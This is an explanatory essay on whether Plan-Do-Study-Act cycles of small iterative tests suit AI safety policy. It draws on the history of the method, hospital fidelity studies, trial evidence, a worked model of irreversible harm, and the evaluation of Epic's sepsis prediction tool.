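# When Small Iterative Tests Can Improve AI Safety Policy, and When Irreversible Harm Rules Them Out

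## The test-and-revise cycle and the problem of irreversible steps

Plan-Do-Study-Act, or PDSA, is a method for improving how an organisation works by running a series of small trials. A team predicts what a change will do, tries it on a small scale, compares the result with the prediction, and then adopts, adapts or abandons the change. The method began in factories, and hospitals now use it for tasks as varied as booking appointments and easing pain after surgery.

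AI policy has its own versions of the idea. Some companies release AI systems in steps and use what they observe to make the next ones safer, which they call iterative deployment. Some regulators let a limited number of firms try out a product under supervision, in a regulatory sandbox, before writing a general rule. As on a hospital ward, the hope is that mistakes will be small and come early enough to correct. That hope is reasonable for a booking form, but much less obviously so for an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies, or for a system that could cause a disaster on its first day of use.

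### The four steps

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, teaches the method to hospitals. Its guide, *Model for Improvement*, gives the simple example of a clinic that wants to know how patients with diabetes will respond if their doctor offers them an appointment about managing their blood sugar.

In the Plan step, the team writes down its questions, its prediction and the data it will collect. It predicts that patients who struggle with their blood sugar will want the appointment, and that the scheduler will find a time that suits both the patient and the diabetes educator. To keep the test as small as possible, one doctor will ask one patient on Tuesday. In the Do step, the doctor asks, the patient gladly accepts, and the team notes any problems or surprises. In the Study step, the team compares the result with its prediction. The patient appreciated the offer,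 and the team scheduled an appointment within one week. In the Act step, the team decides to leave the process as it is, watch the educator's workload, and plan a second cycle with the next five patients.

One patient's agreement is poor evidence of how the next hundred will respond. The method therefore links test cycles, each a little larger than the last or run under different conditions. An emergency department that wants to shorten waits might try a quicker reading of limb x-rays on one shift, revise the paperwork and try again for two days, rearrange the viewing area and continue for two weeks, and only then make the quick reading standard. In practice, hospital teams often follow these steps loosely.

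### From the factory to the ward

*Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010) traces the method to the American statistician Walter Shewhart. In a 1939 book, Shewhart described mass production as three steps, specification, production and inspection, and argued that they should run in a circle rather than a straight line. He matched them to a scientist's steps of forming a hypothesis, carrying out an experiment and testing the hypothesis. W. Edwards Deming, who had edited the lectures behind that book, took a four-step version to Japan in 1950: design the product, make it, sell it, then find out what users think of it. Japanese executives recast this as plan-do-check-act, a name still common in industry. Deming disowned that version, warning that "check" means "hold back" in English.

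Two later additions matter more for policy. In his 1986 version, Deming advised carrying out a change preferably on a small scale, whereas in the 1950 version users judged the product only after it was sold. Then in 1991 Ronald Moen, Thomas Nolan and Lloyd Provost made prediction a required part of planning, so that teams could compare the data with their predictions in the Study step. They argued that one successful test is not enough, because a team needs to predict whether the change will also help under the different conditions it will meet later. Deming settled on the name PDSA in 1993. A year later Gerald Langley, Kevin Nolan and Thomas Nolan added three questions to answer before starting the cycle: what the team wants to accomplish, how it will recognise an improvement, and which change might bring one about. The questions and the cycle together make up the Model for Improvement,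 the version of the method that most hospitals encounter.

### How large should a test be?

*The Improvement Guide*, the handbook by Langley and colleagues, has a rule that teams choose the size of a test by weighing their confidence that the change will help, the consequences of failure, and the readiness of staff. *PDSA Ramping* (2024), a worksheet from Safer Care Victoria, the Australian state's health quality agency, adapts the rule as follows.

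| Confidence in the change | Cost of failure | Staff resistant | Staff indifferent | Staff ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Large | Very small test | Very small test | Very small test |
| Low | Small | Very small test | Very small test | Small test |
| High | Large | Very small test | Small test | Large test |
| High | Small | Small test | Large test | Implement |

The worksheet also includes a model project in which a hospital wants nurses to record complaints at the bedside. The project starts with one nurse recording one complaint on one ward. By the third cycle, a different nurse is recording five complaints, and by the fourth, the ward is recording every complaint for a week. After six cycles over nine weeks, the practice is routine.

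Little's *Revisiting Table 7.1* lists the consequences of failure as injury to patients and staff and wasted time, money and enthusiasm. Little's *Teaching Smart People How to Fail* (2016) adds the anxiety of professionals who have rarely failed. The remedy is the same for all of these. Shannon Welch, an adviser quoted in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *What is the Cost of Failure?*, has teams start with a small test whenever failure would have serious consequences.

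None of the twelve cells reads "do not test". Omitting that option makes sense only if a smaller test means a smaller loss, and Little comes close to stating this assumption when he describes very small tests as having "modest or negligible consequences of failure". Health Quality Ontario's *PDSA*, a Canadian guide, goes further and leaves the consequences of failure out of its rule for choosing a test's scale, since it treats small tests as carrying minimal risk anyway. A second assumption is that the team can undo a change. UPMC's *Tackling Change*, a toolkit from a Pittsburgh hospital group, tells teams, "You can always go back to the way it was yesterday!"

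Both assumptions hold for most changes on a ward, and the first holds even when the stakes are high. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes a team that tested smaller doses of morphine and lighter sedation so that heart-bypass patients could come off their breathing tubes sooner. A mistake could cause serious injury, but a trial with one patient can injure only that patient. Other errors can cause widespread harm even when the test is small. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria released about two dozen rabbits on his estate for shooting, and their descendants overran much of Australia.

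### The case for small steps in politics, and a difficulty

Philosophers and political scientists argued for small corrections well before hospitals took up the idea. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, gave an early version of the argument in a 1940 lecture, reprinted in leontrolski's *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022). He contrasted the Utopian planner, who wants to rebuild society from a blueprint, with the piecemeal engineer, who reforms a single institution such as health insurance or the courts. If a piecemeal reform goes wrong, he argued, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult". The piecemeal engineer also learns more, because someone who changes one institution at a time can see what the change did. Large reforms produce so many effects together that nobody can untangle causes from effects, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*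 summarises the point. To the Utopian objection that a trial in one village shows little about a whole society, so real experiments have to be large, Popper replied that a new tax or a new kind of life insurance is already an experiment under realistic conditions, though it leaves most of society as it was. His case is strong for taxes and insurance, but it assumes that the damage will be small and readjustment easy, and someone has to check those assumptions for each new kind of reform.

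Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, reached a similar position by considering the limits of the human mind. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), he observed that an administrator choosing an inflation policy by the textbook would have to rank every relevant value, list every possible policy and work out the consequences of each. Real administrators consider a few goals and a few familiar options, and predict results from "past experience with small policy steps". They expect only partial success and expect to repeat the process. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), Lindblom pointed to a 2,000-page American federal budget document and doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons that a full review would require. He added that more ambitious attempts at completeness might even make decisions worse. In a passage reprinted in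 Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), he wrote that a policy-maker who proceeds by a succession of small steps avoids serious mistakes. This reasoning depends on later steps resembling earlier ones, and an administrator dealing with a new technology has little past experience to extrapolate from.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what goes wrong in that situation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so entwined with the rest of life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust from untarred roads. By the time other problems were plain, towns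 and jobs had grown up around it. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that remain easy to correct, a remedy close in spirit to Popper's. His dilemma is not an argument against trial and error in general, but it casts doubt on something the PDSA cycle needs, a period when the effects already show and change is still easy.

### Irreversible steps, irreversible harms and delayed harms

People often call a decision irreversible without saying whether they mean the action or the harm it causes. An irreversible step is an action that no one can withdraw, such as publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters). An irreversible harm is damage that remains even if the actor withdraws the action. For example, a hospital can drop a faulty dosing rule in an afternoon, but that won't bring back a patient who died of the wrong dose. A delayed harm becomes visible only after the next decision,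 and it need not be permanent. Suppose a hospital's billing program overcharges patients by small amounts and nobody notices for a year. The hospital can repay the patients, but by then it has installed the program in all its clinics.

Irreversible steps and delayed harms disrupt different parts of the cycle. After an irreversible step, the team can still learn that the change was a mistake, but it can no longer abandon the change in the Act step. Delay makes the Study step misleading, because the figures look good until the harm shows up in them. A trial can cause irreversible harm without disrupting the cycle. Early drug trials expose volunteers to some risk of death, which doctors accept within limits because the trial exposes few people and its result protects many. Keeping a trial small doesn't help when the damage is permanent and as large as it would be at full scale, which is roughly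 what happened with the rabbits.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these distinctions. A regulator must decide how widely to allow a new technology over two periods, which are weighted equally. The technology is bad with probability 0.1. In each period, every unit of scale yields +1 if the technology is good and −6 if it is bad. Full scale is 10 units and a test is 1 unit. One period of use at either scale reveals whether the technology is good or bad. Before then, the expected yield of a unit is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 per period.

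Suppose the regulator can cut the scale back at will. Starting at full scale earns an expected 3 in the first period. In the second, the regulator keeps a good technology and shuts down a bad one, which adds an expected 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 12. Testing first earns only 0.3 in the first period and the same 9 in the second, for a total of 9.3. The small test is too cautious in this case, because starting at full scale reveals the same information and earns more in the first period.

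Now suppose the regulator can expand the technology but never shrink it. Starting at full scale earns 3 in each period, or 6 in all, because a bad technology stays in place. Testing first earns 0.3 in the first period. In the second, it earns 9 from a good technology, which the regulator expands, and loses 0.6 from a bad one, which remains at test size. The total is 8.7, so testing first earns more than starting at full scale.

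If the regulator also learns the truth only after the second decision, the test has no benefit. Testing and then scaling up earns the regulator 0.3 + 3 = 3.3, compared with 6 for starting at full scale.

In the last variant, a good technology yields the same benefits as before, but a bad one causes a one-time loss of 200 at any scale. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2 for starting at full scale, 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 200 = −10.1 for testing first, and 0 for never starting. The regulator should therefore not start. The small test is the worst option, even though it looks like a prudent compromise.

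| Situation | Full scale at once | Test first | Never start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can cut back | 12 | 9.3 | 0 |
| The regulator cannot cut back | 6 | 8.7 | 0 |
| The regulator cannot cut back, and the truth comes too late | 6 | 3.3 | 0 |
| A bad technology costs 200 once, at any scale | −2 | −10.1 | 0 |

In each of the first three rows, testing leaves nine units idle for one period, an expected loss of 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The switches occur because testing has an offsetting benefit only in the second row, where it lets the regulator keep those nine units out of a bad second period, which is worth 0.1 × 9 × 6 = 5.4. In the first row, the regulator could have pulled the units back anyway, and in the third, the warning comes after they have gone in.

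In the fourth row, going straight to full scale beats testing first by 8.1 whatever the size of the damage, and staying out beats both once the damage exceeds 180. This case is extreme because any use of a bad technology causes the whole loss. With many real dangers, a smaller trial may make the disaster less likely, though no less severe. Suppose a bad technology is certain to do its damage of 200 at full scale but has only a one in ten chance of doing so during a test, and the test exposes the danger even if no disaster occurs. Testing first then yields 0.9 + 9 − 2 = 7.9 and is easily the best choice. But if a test without a disaster teaches nothing, and the regulator treats it as proof of safety and scales up, the result is −10.1 again.

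The gain from testing in the second row is an example of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea goes back to two 1974 papers, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* by Claude Henry. If one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, a simple comparison of expected benefits favours the irreversible choice too much. This is true even for someone who isn't averse to risk, because only someone who has kept the choice open can use the information.

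The value of waiting depends on how people learn. In the worked example, the regulator can learn about the technology only by allowing its use. In the simplest version of the argument from 1974, people learn over time whether or not anyone builds. If the regulator could have learned the truth in one period without any use, for instance from laboratory research, waiting would have yielded 9 in every row. That is better than the test in the second row and better than all three choices in the fourth. The case for holding back a dangerous technology is therefore much stronger if people can learn about the danger without using it, which is also relevant to the proposals for speed limits on AI development discussed later.

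### Five questions

A ward, a chatbot company and a national regulator can all put the same questions to a proposed trial.

1. **Does a small test keep the loss small?** If it does, the rule in *The Improvement Guide* is sound advice even where failure is costly. If it does not, a very small test can be worse than either extreme.

2. **Does harm show before the next decision?** A test whose bad news arrives after the expansion has cost time and protected nobody.

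3. **Would the measurements detect it?** A side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand will escape a trial of five patients 99.5 percent of the time. A hospital that then treats ten thousand people should expect about ten cases. Harms that nobody thought to measure can escape a trial of any size.

4. **Does the result hold at larger scale?** One extra appointment is no burden on a diabetes educator, and a hundred might be. Users also change their behaviour once a system is everywhere, and some of them set out to abuse it.

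5. **Can those in charge undo the step, and will they?** The ability to withdraw a product is of little use to an organisation that has come to depend on it. Popper hoped that piecemeal reform would lead politicians to look out for their own mistakes. He also warned that powerful interests attach themselves to the success of a large experiment, and a small one that has gone well for a few cycles soon becomes large.

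## How hospitals have used the cycle

Hospital wards should suit test-and-revise cycles because staff often see the effects of a change within days, keep records on every patient, and can usually return to the old routine. Some teams use the method much as its designers intended, but most published projects depart from it, and randomised trials offer only limited evidence that improvement programmes help patients.

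### A project that followed the method

Leis and Shojania's *A primer on PDSA* describes a project to reduce the unnecessary use of urinary catheters at a hospital in Toronto. A catheter that stays in too long can cause infection, injury and delirium, and the hospital had no routine for deciding when to take one out.

The team ran eight cycles, and only the last reduced catheter use. In the first, which took a day, the team checked whether patients had catheters they did not need. Of 278 patients on the medical wards, 54 had a catheter, and only 17 of those had a good clinical reason for it. For the second cycle, the team predicted that the main cause was emergency department staff inserting unnecessary catheters. Charts and interviews showed that ward staff contributed about as much by leaving catheters in for too long.

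In the third cycle, the team wanted to add a line about catheters to the form that emergency nurses use when they hand a patient over to a ward. It dropped the idea after two weeks because the form never enters the medical record, so nobody could check whether nurses had discussed the catheter, and because emergency staff expected the change to add work. In the fourth cycle, the team traced eight of nine unnecessary catheter insertions on the stroke unit to a standard set of admission orders. Revising those orders required a committee and took six months, so the team moved on to a standing order that would let ward nurses remove catheters without asking a doctor each time.

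Doctors agreed on the criteria in the fifth cycle. In the sixth, six nurses tested the written instructions and found several problems. In the seventh, the team followed 18 consecutive patients and found that nurses had removed every catheter within a day. In the eighth, a four-week pilot, catheter use fell to 7.9 percent on the pilot wards, compared with 12.6 percent on comparison wards. The hospital then extended the pilot to a three-month controlled study before introducing the order on all its medical wards.

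Leis and Shojania defend the small samples, and for most of these questions they are right. If nurses followed the order only 80 percent of the time, they would follow it for 18 patients in a row less than 2 percent of the time. Eighteen patients were therefore enough to show that nurses were using the order, but far too few to show that it was safe, because a complication that follows one removal in twenty has a 40 percent chance of not appearing in a group that size. The team checked safety separately during the pilot, using an electronic alert to find every catheter that staff had put back within 48 hours, and found no inappropriate removals.

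This project does well on all five questions from the previous section. A mistaken removal would hurt one patient and would probably be discovered within two days, and the team had a measure designed to catch it. The controlled study gave some evidence about wider use, and a nurse could always put a catheter back. However, Leis and Shojania chose the project to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often teams work this way.

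### How often teams follow the rules

Researchers use "fidelity" to mean how closely a cycle follows the method's rules. Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic review of the application of the plan–do–study–act method*, searched medical databases for peer-reviewed articles on projects that used the cycle, under the name PDSA or the older plan-do-check-act, and found 73. Twenty-four of the articles gave no details of individual cycles. In two others, the team had left out a step or taken the steps in the wrong order. One of these two recorded one plan, one do, two checks and three acts.

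That left 47 projects to assess. In 14 of them, lessons from one cycle shaped the next, while 29 had only one cycle. Four teams stated a prediction, and seven collected data at least once a month. Only two of the original 73 met every criterion.

Many of the tests were also large. Among projects with unconnected cycles that reported a sample size, the average was 323 observations and the largest was 2,079. Projects with linked cycles started with about 17 observations on average, but only two of the 14 clearly began small and grew as the team gained confidence. Unconnected projects lasted about a year on average, and much of what hospitals published as PDSA was in effect one large change with a measurement before and after.

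Taylor and colleagues also found some support for Deming's dislike of the word "check". Eleven of the 25 projects that used the name PDSA linked their cycles, compared with three of the 22 that used plan-do-check-act. They suggest the wording may have influenced how teams understood the method. Another possible explanation is that PDSA became more common over time, while teams improved for other reasons.

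Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues (2019), in *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?*, examined 120 projects published in 2015 and 2016, of which 72 described their cycles well enough to assess. Some practices had improved since the earlier projects. Fifty-seven of the 72 linked their cycles, and 48 collected data at three or more regular intervals, compared with only 15 of the 47 earlier projects. Part of the improvement may reflect where the projects were published, since 53 of the 120 appeared in one journal, *BMJ Quality Improvement Reports*.

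Only ten of the 72 projects first tested their change on anything smaller than a whole department. The other 62 started with a whole department or full implementation. Knudsen and colleagues suspect that many teams believe a test must be large to have statistical power. Three projects met all four criteria: linked cycles, regular data, small tests and a stated reason for expecting the change to work. None of the 72 projects planned in advance to test its change under different conditions, although Moen, Nolan and Provost had argued for this in 1991. Even the successful projects were therefore weak evidence that their changes would work on another ward.

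Both of these reviews relied on published articles. *Evolving quality improvement support strategies to improve Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle fidelity* (McNicholas, Lennox and colleagues, 2019) used a more direct source, an online log in which 39 teams in north-west London recorded 421 cycles. The teams received training and support and started in three yearly rounds from 2009. Seven of the 421 cycles met every criterion, all in the last round.

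The support staff had begun by giving teams two days of training, mostly lectures, because they wrongly assumed that the method was easy and that clinicians would want to use it. Some clinical academics objected to small samples and to changing a protocol partway through. Other team members saw the records as paperwork for the programme's benefit, and teams often left the cycles to one person. In later rounds, the programme spread the training over the life of each project, required applicants to commit to the method, brought in people from earlier teams and had its own staff work alongside new teams.

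The share of cycles with a stated prediction rose from zero in the first round to 3.3 percent in the second and 17.5 percent in the third, and the share that belonged to a linked series rose from zero to 60 percent. McNicholas and colleagues do not claim that the new training caused these increases. The support staff had also become more experienced, a few participants took part more than once, and the study had no comparison group.

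### What the records leave out

Poor records can make a team's work look worse than it was. Knudsen and colleagues acknowledge that some teams may have run small pilots and thought them too trivial to report. *From purists to pragmatists*, an evaluation of a South African programme for mothers and newborns, describes how teams stopped keeping a paper trail of their activities during the COVID-19 pandemic. The evaluators considered the paperwork inessential as long as a team could describe its project well enough for others to repeat it and had evidence that it worked. They added that a team with high staff turnover might forget what it had tried.

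Poor work can also look good in the records. One London team reported that people were writing up cycles after they knew the results. A prediction written then cannot be wrong, so the team cannot learn from it. Of the 299 London cycles with all four steps filled in, 46 had a Study entry that was not in the past tense. McNicholas and colleagues treated the tense as a sign of whether the team had carried out the test.

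Published projects also overrepresent successes. Of the 120 projects that Knudsen and colleagues studied, 118 (98 percent) reported an improvement. Only 50 teams had set a numerical target, and 32 of them reached it, which is 64 percent of the projects with a target and 27 percent of all projects. Among the 70 teams without a target, 68 reported an improvement, but a team that chooses its measure of success after seeing the data will nearly always find something that got better.

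None of the three studies can show whether following the rules leads to better care. Taylor and colleagues say they did not compare fidelity with results, and McNicholas and colleagues did not assess whether the changes themselves were any good. *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?* offers a small hint. It describes a randomised trial on 33 British hospital wards in which patients reported safety concerns and staff met to plan a response. The programme had no significant effect overall, but the wards that complied most closely improved the most. Compliance may not have caused that improvement, because a well-run ward may be better both at complying with a programme and at improving without one.

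### Where cycles go wrong

In *The problem with Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles*, Reed and Card trace the failures step by step. Julie Reed also co-wrote the first and third fidelity studies. She and Card defend the method and blame hospitals for treating it as simple and investing too little in it. The table shows some of the failures they list.

| Step | What goes wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
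| Before planning | The team misunderstands the problem or does not define success | It solves the wrong problem, or cannot tell whether it has succeeded |
| Plan | The data cannot answer the question, or nobody considers side effects | The team cannot judge the change, which may cause more problems than it solves |
| Do | The team departs from its plan, overlooks surprises, or continues despite severe side effects | It misses lessons, and patients may come to harm |
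| Study | The team skips the analysis or does not share it | It draws biased conclusions, and other teams repeat its mistakes |
| Act | The team expands too soon or never reconsiders its goal | Obstacles appear after the rollout, or work continues on a goal that is out of reach |

Reed and Card attribute the skipped Study step partly to hospital culture, where staff see time for reflection as a luxury. People leave, priorities shift, and teams feel finished once they have made their change. Some teams get stuck in the Do step, and others jump from Do to Act. Either way, they go to the trouble of starting small but don't use the information that was supposed to justify it.

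Continuing despite harm is more dangerous. A small test limits the damage only if someone ends it when it goes badly, and the person best placed to end it is often the one who proposed the change. Dixon-Woods and Martin (2016), two British health services researchers, observe that people who introduce a local improvement are sometimes so sure of its value that they see no need to evaluate it. Reed and Card want teams to think about possible side effects in the Plan step. A team could also write down, next to its prediction, the result that would make it stop at once.

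Expanding too soon is the failure that the fidelity studies document best. Knudsen and colleagues assessed 72 projects and found that 62 had no small-scale stage. Reed and Card warn that such teams discover the barriers to wider use only after the rollout, and then face the disruption of withdrawing a change that many people have already adopted. A ward can usually manage that disruption, though the effort is wasted and staff become less willing to try the next idea.

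### Problems "too big and hairy" for the method

Critics have also asked whether some problems are unsuitable for the cycle. The question arose from an evaluation of Safer Clinical Systems, a British programme in which clinical teams looked for hazards in their own work and tried to remove them. The evaluators, including Dixon-Woods and Martin, judged some of the problems "too big and hairy" for small tests by local teams and called for clarity about when the method is appropriate.

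Dixon-Woods and Martin later gave the example of a cancer clinic that is overcrowded because blood results arrive late. The delay may come from interconnected processes that nobody in the clinic controls. Trainee doctors, who are often asked to run improvement projects, have neither the authority nor the training to redesign those processes. They may create a workaround that leaves the underlying problem in place and adds a new risk.

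Dixon-Woods and Martin also worry that changes that succeed locally can together create new risks. If each hospital develops its own way of alerting doctors to a test result, a doctor who moves between hospitals may wait for an alert that never comes, even if each version passed its local tests. No hospital would see this danger in its own data, because it arises from the differences between hospitals. They conclude that some problems need a common solution for the whole health system, which experts should develop in simulations and a few designated hospitals before others adopt it.

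Reed and Card reply that the cycle suits any improvement problem, "no matter how big and hairy", because they see it as a practical form of the scientific method. They say larger problems call for the same method, but with more preparation, money and expertise, and with senior managers who can change things that front-line staff cannot. Reed and Card also reject the common belief that the method means trying a change on one patient, then three, then five. They argue that a cycle can succeed even when the project fails, for instance by revealing early that a goal is unrealistic.

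This reply works well for the cancer clinic, where a manager in charge of both the clinic and the laboratory could try a new schedule for blood tests and see whether the queue shrinks. It works less well for the alerts, because no hospital can test a common standard alone. It also makes the method hard to fault, since its defenders can blame almost any disappointing result on a lack of resources.

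For problems with irreversible or widespread harm, the disagreement leaves out the most important issue, which is whether the harm can be detected early and reversed. Reed and Card write about complexity, which more resources do help with. But more staff and better statistics cannot recall something that has already spread, or reveal in the first month a harm that takes ten years to develop.

### Whether improvement programmes help patients

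Project reports in this field have long been more favourable than trials. *Organizational interventions to implement improvements in patient care* describes a 1998 review of 55 studies of continuous quality improvement, the family of methods that includes PDSA. Only three were randomised trials, and none of them found a benefit.

The evidence has grown since then. Hill, Stephani and colleagues (2020), in *The effectiveness of continuous quality improvement for developing professional practice*, searched for trials up to February 2019 and found 28 that compared continuous quality improvement with ordinary practice or with another way of managing change. All 28 randomised groups such as hospitals or clinics rather than individual patients. Nineteen used PDSA or the Model for Improvement.

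The programmes improved clinical processes more often than patient outcomes. Of the 24 trials that measured processes, such as whether staff gave a recommended treatment, 11 found at least one statistically significant benefit. Of the 17 that measured patient outcomes, 11 found no significant benefit, and only three found one on at least half of the outcomes they measured. Of the nine PDSA trials that reported patient outcomes, three found any benefit.

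These counts do not show that the programmes are useless. Fifteen of the 28 ran for a year or less, which may be too short for better routines to affect patients' health. Hill and colleagues point out that audits, feedback and team meetings have become normal management practice, so the comparison groups may have used some of the same methods. But the counts may also overstate the benefits, because a trial that measures many outcomes will sometimes find a benefit by chance, and 26 of the 28 had weaknesses on several standard checks for bias. The two most reliable trials found no difference for patients.

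A larger trial better shows what happens when a health service promotes the method nationally. *Effectiveness of a national quality improvement programme to improve survival* (2019) reports on EPOCH, which aimed to reduce deaths after emergency abdominal surgery in 93 British hospitals. Senior clinicians learned to use PDSA cycles and other improvement techniques to introduce a care pathway with 37 components. The researchers divided the hospitals into 15 regional groups, which joined the programme in random order over 85 weeks. This let them compare each hospital before and after it joined, and separate the programme's effect from any general trend.

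The trial found no reduction in deaths from the programme. About 16 percent of patients died within 90 days, both in hospitals that had joined and in those still waiting to join. After statistical adjustment, the estimated death rate was 11 percent higher with the programme, but the plausible range ran from 4 percent lower to 28 percent higher. These results are not good evidence of harm, but they make a large benefit unlikely.

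*Improving care at scale* (Stephens, Peden and colleagues, 2018) examined how the hospitals had carried out the programme, before anyone knew the result. Of the 74 hospitals that answered a question about PDSA, four had used it often, 45 sometimes and 25 not at all. Researchers who observed six hospitals found that none followed the method strictly, though teams did try changes on a small scale and revise them, usually without a numerical goal. Only 11 of the programme's 37 components were targeted for improvement by more than half of the responding hospitals, and uptake of the rest varied.

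Stephens and colleagues regard the shortcuts as rational choices by people with too little time. The clinicians in charge received one day of training, a half-day follow-up, and no funded time for the work. Each hospital got £3,700. Only 15 of 71 respondents described active support from their hospital's board.

EPOCH is therefore weak evidence about well-run cycles. It is still very relevant to policymakers because it shows what busy organisations do when a national programme encourages them to use the method but gives them little other support. A programme that aims for a better result would need a source of extra time and expertise.

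A similar programme with more support reported better results. *Evaluation of the Collaborative Use of an Evidence-Based Care Bundle* describes how 28 British hospitals introduced six measures for the same kind of surgery, with meetings every three months and help from regional improvement teams. According to *Delay to surgery in acute perforated and ischaemic gastrointestinal pathology*, deaths within 30 days, adjusted for patients' risk, fell from 5.3 to 4.5 percent. The shorter list of measures and the extra help may well explain the better results. But the fall is measured against the hospitals' own earlier results, so survival may have been improving anyway.

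More recent reviews are narrower in scope and report similar results. In 2025, *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* reviewed 15 randomised trials in which trained local staff promoted a change. Eight measured patient outcomes, and three of those found an improvement. *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, also from 2025, includes the Safer Patients Initiative, a British programme that worked with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. An independent evaluation compared four participating hospitals with 18 others and found that only one of 11 changes in staff survey results favoured the participants.

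In 2024, *Quality improvement in public–private partnerships in low- and middle-income countries* found 90 studies that were uncontrolled or only described a project, and 11 reports of randomised trials, seven of which compared the groups' results. In one of those seven, facilities with an improvement programme had fewer stillbirths and newborn deaths. Improvement work can evidently save lives in some places, but the research does not support assuming that it will wherever people adopt the cycle.

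### Bodies with weaker data

EPOCH also shows how hard it is to learn whether a change has helped, even under good conditions. The researchers had a clear outcome (death), a national audit that was already collecting data, a random starting order and about 16,000 patients, but they still could not rule out a 28 percent increase in the death rate. A regulator, or a company with a new product, may have no list of the people affected, no agreed measure of harm and no comparison group without the product. In that case, a few months without reported harm are very weak evidence that a release is safe.

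Such a body would have to arrange its measurements before a trial begins. Even with a national audit in place, only about half of the hospitals that answered the EPOCH survey had set up a system to record data as they treated patients. It would also help to keep some users or regions on the old arrangement for comparison.

The London teams had coaches, but even in their best round they wrote down a prediction for fewer than one cycle in five, so encouragement alone is unlikely to produce careful cycles. A regulator could require a dated prediction and a stopping rule, and have someone outside the project review the data before any expansion. If the regulator cannot get useful data, a small first step may still limit the damage from a local harm, but each further step exposes more people while the regulator learns little about the risk.

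## AI tools in hospitals

The projects above changed how hospital staff work. Hospitals now also use AI software that predicts which patients will deteriorate or marks out a tumour on a scan. This software needs testing and revision too, and small iterative tests should suit it as well as they suit other changes on a ward. However, one of the best-known tools spread to hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers had properly tested it.

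### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages organs and can kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a tool that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, and several outside tests then found it inaccurate.

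Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the test that drew the most attention in 2021. They checked the tool's scores against records of 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The tool missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to help one patient whose treatment was late.

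Researchers often summarise such results with the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

Most of the gap came from how each side defined success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also among the tool's inputs, so it could appear accurate by flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition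 was of little use to a hospital. According to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Epic replied that the study had omitted the fine-tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the tool.

A larger trial by Epic would not have exposed this problem, because the same definition would have produced the same inflated score on a million patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so Michigan's result alone does not show how well the tool performs elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the tool did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses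 at once.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* called the advice to train on local data a major shift.

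Wong, Singh and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site, but it still leaves much of the work to each hospital.

The right alert threshold varied widely between hospitals. A threshold of 14 caught 60 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, while the threshold that caught the same share at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta was 37. Copying the other hospital's threshold would have caused Michigan to miss more patients and Emory's staff to face more false alarms.

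False alarms also remained common, mainly because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the tool was most accurate, about 1.8 percent of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. Among 10,000 such patients, the tool would flag about 108 of the 180 with sepsis. It would also flag 4 percent of the other 9,820, or about 390 people, so only about one in five flagged patients would have sepsis.

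Epic took outside criticism into account in its revision, much as the Act step requires. But in August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released the new version, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a tool on real patients as they arrive but hides the output from the people treating them. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The tool reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts which of them will need surgery for a blockage. Doctors hoped it would spare the other infants years of scans and some painful tests.

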